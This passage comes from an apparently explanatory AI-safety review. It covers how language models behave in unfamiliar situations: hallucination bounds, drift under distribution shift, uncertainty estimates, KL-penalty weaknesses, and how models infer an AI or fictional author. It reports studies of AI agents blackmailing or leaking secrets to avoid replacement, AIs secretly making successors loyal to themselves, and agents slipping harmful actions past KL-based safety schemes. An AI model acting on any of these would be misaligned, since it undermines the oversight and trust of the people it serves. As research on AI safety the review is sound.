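Evidence from real models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a loop in 30% of its responses when it always took the most likely token. The larger model whose outputs it had learned from did so in 4%. For one problem, Pipis and colleagues had both models continue, with some randomness, from the point where the smaller one had begun to loop. GPT-5 classified 34 of the larger model's 50 continuations as containing a key insight, against 1 of the smaller model's 50. Most of the models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones, but the Phi-4 reasoning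 models looped more on easy ones, often because they found the answer and then kept restating it. So confusion between situations is probably one of several causes of looping.

In another experiment on the puzzle, the researchers replaced 0.1% of the training examples with ones that only looped between the start and the junction. This barely affected the model's predictions early in a new run, but once the model had looped for a while, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 in most runs. An ideal Bayesian predictor would do the same. Each loop has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary example and 1 in a looping one, so five loops would outweigh the initial odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a looping example. H′ took over in much the same way in the toy case. Here, however, the training data included the odd behaviour, so the experiment shows that a network can switch to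 a rare pattern it has seen but leaves open whether it would produce an unseen one.

### How much probability belongs to the unseen

Even in familiar situations, people keep doing things that are missing from any finite record. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often. If N₁ of N observations are of a kind that occurs exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind, called the *missing mass*, is about N₁/N. This is because if we remove one observation at random and treat it as the next one, the chance that the rest contain none like it is N₁/N. If 10,000 help-desk tickets record one action each, and 1,200 of those actions occur only once, about 12% of future tickets should involve an action that is not in the record.

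Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, whose truth nobody could work out from the rest of the data. They prove that, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ N₁/N − miscalibration − small corrections.

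A calibrated model has to give unseen facts roughly their true total probability. But the training data doesn't separate true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunches in a calibrated model's output should be fabricated.

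Kalai and colleagues show that cross-entropy training makes it harder for a model to escape by being badly calibrated. If the total probability the model gives to all statements above some probability threshold differs from how often those statements really occur, multiplying their probabilities by a suitable factor and renormalising would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with only a small difference between the two.

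Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a version that doesn't need calibration. If a model spreads probability across unseen statements, most of it falls on falsehoods because truths are so rare, and if it concentrates the probability on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false because the model has no basis for choosing it over the others. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, then on average at least 99.9% of the probability on unseen statements goes to false ones. In this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training data can avoid hallucination entirely.

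The missing mass also depends on how the data were put together. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50%. They also deliberately made the models overconfident about things they had seen by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

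These results apply to actions more directly than the word "hallucination" suggests. Das and Srivastava point out that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the data can produce. If the source is a trusted policy, a hallucination is an action that the trusted humans would never take. A model of the help desk that can't tell which unseen actions people might take would put most of its 12% on actions they never take, however well it predicts overall.

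However, human actions are usually less arbitrary than what someone ate for lunch. The theorems assume that all unseen possibilities are equally, or almost equally, likely to be real. That assumption is badly wrong for a help desk, where an unseen polite apology is far more likely than an unseen theft. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about things that follow learnable rules. The better a model has learned how people behave, the more of the 12% it can assign to things they might actually do.

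The missing mass is also a total, but how it is divided among actions matters to an agent. Suppose 12% is spread evenly over a million unseen actions. Making one particular action certain then takes 15.9 nats. If 1,000 of them would serve the agent's goal equally well, making it certain that the agent takes one of those requires only 9.0 nats. An agent willing to use any of many methods can therefore reach its goal through actions whose individual probabilities look negligible. The theorems don't establish how many of the million would be harmful.

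Finally, the estimate assumes that future situations come from the same distribution as past ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar prompts as a separate source of error. The 12% applies to the next ordinary day at the help desk, but an agent that can choose or create its own circumstances can end up in other situations. For a kind of situation that has never occurred, N₁ and N are both zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

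## What neural networks predict as inputs move away from their training data

An ideal Bayesian predictor's forecast becomes less definite wherever the explanations that fit its data disagree. A neural network has only one set of weights, and its forecasts need not become less definite on inputs unlike its training data. Experiments have found that some networks' forecasts do become less definite on such inputs, while others' become more definite.

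### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that the predictions of ordinary networks drift towards the *optimal constant solution* as inputs become less like the training data. This is the prediction that would have the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same prediction for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it matches the overall frequencies of the training labels. If 30% of the help-desk tickets used for training concern passwords, it gives "passwords" a probability of 0.3 for every ticket.

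"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" tests whether predictions move toward the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimizes training loss if the input is ignored. It uses eight datasets, with shifts that include blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. The paper measures the size of a shift by training a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, since larger differences are easier to detect. As the shift grew, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution with all three loss functions tested. Some of the networks predicted a number by giving a mean and a variance, and their variance rose, which rules out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller.

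Kang and colleagues favour an explanation based on the *biases*, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds to its signal. Each layer also multiplies the signal by a matrix of weights, which training shapes to pass on the patterns in the training data. These patterns use only a few of the available directions. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so it shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

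Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. When the researchers altered images of handwritten digits to mislead the network, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave predictions closer to the constant when the faces were blurry, but further from it when they were speckled with noise. It predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A very unusual input can therefore still contain a feature that the network responds to strongly, and an agent that searches for high-scoring situations is more likely than chance to find such inputs.

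Only one of the eight datasets was text, a set of Amazon reviews that a small language network called DistilBERT had to classify. To enlarge the shift, the researchers kept only the new users' reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may account for some of the drift.

The best constant prediction for a base model is the overall frequency of each token, with "the" and the comma near the top. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the 410-million-parameter model Pythia moves towards these frequencies as its predictions become more uncertain. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, the average of −ln P under the model's own distribution, which is high when the probability is widely spread. Some neurons in the last layer raise or lower each token's score in proportion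 to the logarithm of its frequency. Others, which they found in models of up to 7 billion parameters, shrink all the scores together, which makes the model less confident but usually doesn't change its top choice.

Language models therefore have internal mechanisms for hedging, but these hedge between words rather than between actions. Suppose "Delete", "the" and "logs" have overall frequencies of one in a million, 5% and one in 100,000. A model that reverted completely to token frequencies would give "Delete the logs" a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³, and an agent would need about 28 nats to raise that probability to 1. This model would be hard to exploit with a budget of 20 nats, but it would also write gibberish. Real base models almost never revert this far, because even a prompt about an unprecedented situation consists of familiar words in grammatical sentences.

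Later training can also replace the default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues further trained the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every question the model had been unable to answer was B or C, in equal proportions. On new, similarly unfamiliar questions, its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the correct answers were instead spread evenly over four letters, the model's guesses were also spread evenly over those letters.

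The same thing happened with rewards. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options was worth −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if declining to answer also earned −3, and declined if declining earned 0. Designers can use this to choose a cautious default. More worryingly, when all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it learned to give unfamiliar answers close to full marks. An agent that seeks reward from such a model has a reason to give unfamiliar answers.

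### Fallback behaviours

Since some of a prompt is nearly always familiar, a language model can base its prediction on that part. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied sentences that take a surprising turn, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". A model might continue from the last word alone and predict what usually follows "ate". Or it might ignore the last word and predict what the rest of the sentence would lead one to expect. Call these predictions p_L and p_G. Small networks trained on English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages produced something close to

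p ∝ p_G^λ₁ × p_L^λ₂,

where the exponents set how much each part of the context counts. In some cases this formula predicted a network's output almost as well as a second network trained on the same data did. Multiplying the two predictions favours words that are plausible under both. If larger models combine whole situations in a similar way, a prompt about an AI system designing its successor would produce whatever is plausible both for an engineer editing training code and for an AI in a story. The result would be specific and coherent, although no example of the combined situation supports it.

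In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what language models do when they run out of knowledge partway through a task. They wrote 95 questions with short lists of answers and asked for more answers than exist, as in "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". They tested models of different sizes from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, including, in some cases, copies saved during pretraining. The models mainly repeated earlier answers, reworded earlier text, or invented plausible falsehoods, behaviours the paper calls *fallbacks*.

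Weaker models mostly repeated themselves. Larger models, and models trained for longer, gave more correct answers but also invented more false ones. Some questions were about people and things that do not exist, so every answer to them was wrong. Inventions made up about 15% of these answers in models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% in larger models. The pattern held when the prompt did not ask for 25 answers. Repeated answers fell from 16.4 per list in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

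Within single responses the order was reversed, with a model typically giving correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeating itself. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced the repetition but increased the inventions. Nearly all of the instruction-tuned models invented more when asked for only the facts they were sure of. Some models did learn from examples to stop, and Llama 3 often changed the subject when its prompt contained lists that ended properly.

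These experiments tested recall of facts in models from 2024 or earlier, so they are indirect evidence about actions in current models. But they make the artificial-language experiment by LeBrun and colleagues less reassuring. Small networks in that experiment gave their misplaced probability mostly to jumbled text, but if stronger models replace jumbles with fluent inventions, more of their misplaced probability goes to text that an agent could act on. Ivgi and colleagues also suggest that once a model has settled on a fallback, the tokens that continue it may get high probabilities. If so, the output would not show the uncertainty that led to the invention.

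### Variance collapse

Robotics provides a clear example of false confidence. Robots often learn from demonstrations before they learn from rewards, and a KL penalty then keeps them close to a reference policy learned from the demonstrations. For each state, this policy's neural network predicts a mean action, such as how far to turn a door handle, and a variance, which is lower when the network is more confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that the variance often falls almost to zero in states that the demonstrations never reached.

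This happens because training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. The network learns how much the expert's actions vary in the states the expert visited, and it uses its capacity to fit those states. The loss does not reward a large variance anywhere else. In these experiments, the predicted variance in unvisited states kept shrinking as training went on.

To see what this does to a KL penalty, suppose that the agent's action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference policy's has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and that both follow a normal distribution. The divergence is

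KL(agent‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the agent's policy and the reference policy are Gaussians whose means differ by 0.3, and the agent's standard deviation, σ, is 0.1. If the reference policy's standard deviation, σ₀, is 0.3, the divergence is about 1.2 nats. It rises to about 54 nats if σ₀ is 0.03, and to over 5,500 if σ₀ is 0.003. The agent's policy is the same in all three cases, so its penalty rises only because the reference policy is concentrated more narrowly around a guess.

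The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest towards the reference policy in the states where that policy is least reliable. It also makes training unstable, since the pull grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation of a robot hand opening a door. They gave several reference policies the same mean actions and changed only how the variance was computed. Agents trained with variances from neural networks, including *ensembles* of several separately trained networks, succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. Agents trained with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose variance grows away from the data by design, succeeded nearly every time. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not solve the problem, because the variance has to rise in unfamiliar states and a minimum only keeps it from approaching zero.

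This seems to contradict the image experiments, in which the predicted variance increased with the shift. The type of input may explain the difference. The explanation based on shrinking signals is about inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs, whereas the door simulation describes each state with 39 numbers. No experiment has tested whether input type is the reason. Base models may be more like the image networks because their inputs have many dimensions, but their training data also contain no examples that would teach them to be uncertain in unprecedented situations.

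The KL penalty fails in the door experiments because the reference policy assigns too little probability to good actions, so an agent has to use part of its KL budget to avoid the policy's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, in which a base model assigns so much probability to bad actions that an agent can take them with only a small KL penalty.

In language models, the nearest equivalent is a wrong answer with low entropy. Evidence is mixed on how well entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems set in worlds with absurd rules and found that entropy was often higher for wrong answers. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that the entropies of working and failing programs overlapped heavily on a set of programming problems, and that failing programs often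 had low entropy throughout. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual relation between entropy and error reverses when people ask for citations. A model can write an invented reference with low entropy, presumably because references follow a regular format.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a perfectly calibrated entropy would not separate variation in the world (*aleatoric* uncertainty) from the model's lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty), a distinction the safety schemes need. Suppose a base model gives a 50% probability to an administrator deleting some logs. It could give that same probability because half of all administrators would delete them, or because all administrators would do the same thing and the model has not learned which.

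A formula in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) makes the difference precise. Let θ stand for one of the candidate models that fit the data, as in a Bayesian mixture. Then

H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ).

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual candidates, which is the aleatoric part. The second term measures how much the candidates disagree, which is the epistemic part. If every candidate gives deletion a probability of 0.5, the terms are 0.69 and 0 nats. If half the candidates give it 1 and half give it 0, the terms are 0 and 0.69 nats. The total is the same in both cases, and only the total can be calculated from a single next-token distribution.

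A model's predicted probabilities reflect both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in what people do, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. The argument for placing some trust in common human behaviour applies only to the aleatoric part, but a quantilizer or a likelihood filter treats both parts alike.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to separate the two kinds by changing the training data. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the second after it has seen the first. If administrators really do vary, one administrator's choice says nothing about the next one's, and the prediction stays at 0.5. If they all act alike, one answer settles the matter and the prediction jumps to 1. The estimated variance of the true probability of an answer y is

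V(y) = p(y) × [p(second answer is y | first answer is y) − p(y)],

which is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. In experiments with an artificial language and a simulated grid world, this test detected false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained none.

The method needs two people's answers to the same question, but most documents on the web record only one continuation of each situation. Its guarantees also cover only new questions drawn from the same source as the training questions. It could help with the confusion between situations that Pipis and colleagues analysed, where a model averages over server failures that it can't tell apart. It can't be used for an AI system designing its successor, because there are no human answers to collect.

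Ensembles avoid the need for pairs by treating disagreement between separately trained networks as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. But networks that share a limitation will make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that disagreement can't reveal errors caused by the limited capacity of the whole model family. They also find that disagreement shrinks as models get larger, though more slowly than the capacity error, so it should capture a growing share of the models' epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles also lose diversity when their members share part of their training. This is hard to avoid because training a large base model several times from scratch is very expensive, and the cheaper alternative is to make small variations on one trained model.

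Other methods account for what the tokens mean. "Delete the logs" and "Erase the logs" describe the same action, so probability split between them should not count as doubt about what to do. A common approach, described in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) instead compares the meanings of the candidate next tokens. These methods suit factual questions, where only one answer is right and a split between meanings is a sign of ignorance, better than they suit actions, where different people can reasonably do different things.

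Data on how people's judgments vary helps separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates the two separately. On a dataset in which several people had labelled each text, the aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.78 with their disagreement, while the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors. The aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only on data with labels from several people.

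*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines ignorance as the gap between a model and an ideal model that has learned the true distribution. This approach doesn't work for situations no human could be in, because they have no true distribution to measure the gap from.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to predict when robots that imitate people will fail. It combines the entropy of the robot's planned actions with a separate detector that checks whether the robot's recent observations look unfamiliar. The detector can raise an alarm even when the policy assigns high probability to a wrong action, but it doesn't show what a person would have done instead.

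### When the context announces something unusual

When a prompt states that a situation is strange, a good predictor should expect stranger behaviour. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested this with sentences from experiments on human reading. One text introduces Mary as either boring or surprising, then has her dig a hole with either a shovel or a fork. When Mary has been introduced as surprising, people find the fork easier to process than the shovel by the end of the sentence.

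The language models responded only partly in this way. Calling Mary surprising made "fork" more probable, but still less probable than "shovel". On average, the typical word stayed more probable in all nine models and all four kinds of context tested, which included dreams and text-message conversations. When reasoning models rated how well each word fitted, they preferred the unusual one if the cues for it were obvious, but often failed to when the cues were subtler.

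Ranking the typical word first is not necessarily a mistake. People can dig a hole with countless odd things, so a shovel could be the most likely single tool even if nine surprising people in ten would choose something else. A sentence-completion task is a better test because it measures the whole spread of answers. Calling the character surprising raised the entropy of people's completions from 1.62 to 2.56, but the models' only from 1.77 to 2.04. For dreams, people's entropy rose by 0.39 and the models' by 0.13. In both cases, the models' entropy rose only about a third as much as people's.

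The experiments suggest that a network's predictions depend more on which familiar features remain in a situation than on how strange the situation is. Networks tend to spread probability across many outcomes when an input lacks the features they rely on, or when the text says that something odd is coming. They tend to wrongly concentrate probability on a few outcomes when the input contains a strong but misleading cue, such as noise that resembles wrinkles or the standard format of a citation. A log of an AI system modifying its successor would look much like any other engineering log, so it would be full of strong cues. A base model might therefore predict the next command with confidence and give little weight to the one thing that is new about the situation.

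A model's confidence also depends on how it was trained. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models with assistant training have a median entropy close to zero when they continue their own side of a conversation, and much higher entropy on ordinary web text. Using such a model as the reference would therefore give sharper probabilities than using a base model, whether or not the situation justifies them. Even with a base model, an agent's transcript gradually fills with text that no human wrote. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors then accumulate, and cites earlier work in which the entropy per token kept rising as models continued their own text by sampling tokens at random. Always taking the most likely token instead tends to produce loops. So whether a base model becomes more or less confident over a long task can depend on how the agent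 chooses tokens.

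## Whose behaviour the model predicts when no human could be in the situation

When a base model predicts the next line in a log of an AI system designing its successor, the prediction depends on how much probability the model gives to each possible writer. The writer could be a human engineer, a real AI system or a machine in a story, and each would act differently.

### Averaging over possible actors

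Let k stand for a possible actor, h for the text so far and a for an action. By the rules of probability,

P(a | h) = Σ P(k | h) × P(a | h, k).

The first factor is the probability that k is the writer, and the second is the probability that k would take the action. The sum has the same form as the Bayesian mixture, but its candidates are different actors instead of different theories about one human. Documents have authors, so a network that predicts documents well should produce roughly these probabilities, even if it doesn't calculate the sum explicitly.

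In this example, which uses invented numbers, a log shows someone editing the training code of a new AI system. The harmful action is to make the new system secretly loyal to whoever is editing the code.

| Possible actor | Probability of being the writer | Probability of the harmful action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| AI as news reports describe it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.050 |
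| AI from fiction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.202 |

The model gives the harmful action a probability of about 20%, although a human expert would take it only 1% of the time. Roughly three quarters of that 20% comes from the fictional AI. An agent could take the action every time while diverging from this model by 1.6 nats, compared with 4.6 nats if the model predicted only the human expert.

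The model may still be an excellent predictor. If 30% of the documents that begin like this log are stories, a model that gave fiction less weight would have a higher training loss. But it would be wrong to assume that the model's predictions are about the trusted policy.

The writer's actions are also evidence about who the writer is. After one harmful action, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the writer is the fictional AI from 0.3 to 0.74 and lowers the probability that the writer is the human expert from 0.2 to 0.01. If each actor's choices are independent, a second harmful action then has a probability of about 0.4. An agent needs 2.5 nats to make both actions certain, but would need 9.2 nats if the model were sure the writer was the human expert.

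### When the text points to an AI author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good predictive model will predict an AI author for some texts, even when the user wants a human one. The paper compares a pretrained model to a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. To predict the next words, the model infers what events in the world probably produced the words so far. A prompt therefore fixes the text so far but not what produced it. A user can head a document as a report from a respected laboratory, but the model may still assign some probability to a different author.

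The quality of a text is also evidence about its author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Suppose that, before considering a research paper's quality, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a human wrote it. If one human author in a million could have produced its main result, but one AI author in a hundred could, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of an AI. The growing amount of AI-written text on the internet also raises the initial odds of an AI author.

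Hubinger and colleagues saw a sign of this in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. Its continuation of an article about the future of AI ended with a statement that an AI had written the article. They acknowledge that the model had received some instruction training, which may have made such a statement more likely.

The main concern in "Conditioning Predictive Models" is that a model may predict what a powerful AI with bad intentions would write. The training data don't need to contain text from such an AI. The model only has to represent the possibility that one exists and what it might do, just as a person can imitate a scheming machine without having met one. Asking for something no human is likely to produce, such as a complete solution to AI alignment within a year, makes such an AI relatively more plausible as the author.

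Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find a weakness in each:

- The prompt could describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for instance after a nuclear war that AI safety researchers survive. But a powerful AI that already existed could have faked the evidence for such a world. If the model gives that possibility a probability of one in 10,000, a described world less likely than that will mainly point to the AI.
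- Developers could train only on data from before capable AI existed. The model would then lack recent knowledge, and users could ask it only about the past.
- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. A few missed documents would contradict that rule, and a capable AI could also get people to write what it wanted.
- The prompt could describe a world in which developers build AI by safe methods. The user would first need to know which methods are safe.
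- Users could split a project into many short tasks, each of which a human could plausibly have done. If each task has an independent probability p of producing the prediction of a malign AI, users should expect one after about 1/p tasks. They also can't keep feeding the answers back in, because a year's research that appears overnight is itself a sign of an AI author.
- Users could accept only proofs that a computer can check. Most useful outputs, however, have no formal test.
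- Users could ask the model how to prompt it safely. They would then have to trust that the answer predicts a human's advice.
- Users could ask for nothing beyond what humans would probably produce. This gives up the superhuman work that people might most want from the model.

Much of this reasoning concerns models far more capable than those of 2023, and no experiment tests the scenario with a malign superintelligence. But the basic inference from a text's quality to its author requires only Bayes' rule and AI systems that are good at some things. This inference may also get stronger as base models improve, because better predictors are better at detecting signs that a human didn't write a text. Hubinger and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of conditioning a model, so training a model towards very high scores could raise the probability it assigns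 to an AI author, much as a demanding prompt does.

The successor log's contents identify its writer as an AI, so modest requests don't solve the problem. The prediction then depends on what kind of AI the model infers the writer to be.

### The alignment prior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this expectation the *alignment prior*, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model predicts for a given persona, such as an AI assistant. To find its source, they compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in *midtraining*, a final stage of base-model training that uses higher-quality data.

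One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed material about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The remaining two learned from unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, written by language models, that made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

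The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from texts about AI safety. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The prompts for the base models began by stating that the model was an AI. Given that opening, a model assigns almost no probability to the actor being the human expert from the worked example, so the test measures how the model predicts AIs will act.

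The synthetic documents described situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks, and the researchers made no synthetic documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The figures after post-training are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios | After post-training, textbook scenarios |
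|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI material removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The alignment documents had the clearest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. The misalignment documents had a much smaller effect in the base model, and none on the textbook scenarios. Perhaps the unfiltered text already contained so many stories and warnings about dangerous AI that more of them added little.

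All four models went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with alignment documents shrank from 36 percentage points to about 25 on the article scenarios. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with alignment documents got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to post-training data that dealt mostly with misuse by people rather than with AI systems seeking power.

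The model trained with misalignment documents went from the worst score before post-training to the second best after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, developers can't rank finished assistants by the alignment priors of their base models.

A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so its 45% may partly reflect confusion about the format rather than an expectation that AIs misbehave. Such confusion doesn't explain the scores of 9% and 6%, which are far below chance. The percentages are averages over many scenarios and don't give the probability of a misaligned action in any particular one.

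A bigger limitation is that the alignment documents closely resembled the test. Each article scenario had about 2,800 of them on average, and the textbook scenarios covered related subjects. Tice and colleagues say this similarity may be the main reason the documents worked so well. General fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion, had a much weaker effect. The alignment documents also had little effect on the models' scores for ordinary personality traits such as extraversion. Each test question was a single-step choice between two written options, and the models were too small to act as capable agents.

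### How long the expectation lasts

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only at the end of base-model training, using a tenth as many tokens. This changed the base models even more. Misaligned choices on the article scenarios fell to 1% with alignment documents and rose to 74% with misalignment documents. After post-training, and without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 15% and 46%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. A relatively small amount of text late in training can therefore make a model predict more or less misalignment from AIs.

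In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. A special marker before each reflection showed that the assistant was speaking. Models with 3 billion parameters that saw these reflections from the start of pretraining made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI risk, while models that saw them only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Adding reflections only at the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

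The two experiments may have produced different results because they inserted different kinds of text. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues described AIs facing choices much like those in the test, so a model could apply them fairly directly. The reflections commented on ordinary web documents, so a model had to learn a more general character from them. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when post-training did not connect the assistant to the character in the reflections. A model that has learned a good character can still predict a different one if the prompt or later training leads it to.

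Unrelated training can also erase the effect of a small intervention. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after about 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The documents totalled only about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used even for their late insertion, so the amount of text probably matters a great deal.

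### How post-training selects among personas

According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is, just as each action in the worked example was evidence about the writer. This would explain *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to insert security flaws into code also begins to express a wish to harm people. A malicious character is more likely to write flawed code, so training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate malicious characters generally.

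Fictional AIs seem to be among the available characters. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a standard example from discussions of AI takeover, and post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged it. Because the opening words strongly implied a secret goal, the example is evidence of where the model found one, but not that it already had one.

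A base model may also draw partly on human characters when it predicts what an AI assistant will do. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual assistant persona. Much the same pattern appeared in a base model. Pushing base models' activity towards the assistant end of this range made them write more like helpful human professionals, such as consultants and coaches.

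Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties a model only loosely to this persona. Models stayed close to it during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted from it during emotional conversations and when asked about their own inner workings, sometimes into bizarre or harmful behaviour. A successor log contains both kinds of material, so a model might stay in its usual role while it edits code and leave that role when the log turns to what the model is and whether its values will survive.

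Post-training can also change predictions about things other than the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin. Heads would lead to a simple probability problem, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A safety scheme that uses a post-trained model as its reference can therefore get probabilities that reflect the assistant's preferences, even when the text isn't about the assistant.

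### Evidence from agents

Multiple-choice tests reveal little about what a model does when it has tools and a goal. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulated companies that planned to replace their AI agents or whose plans conflicted with the agents' goals. Models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

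Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models had done this. They considered whether post-training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether good behaviour in other tasks had generalised badly. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in such a story.

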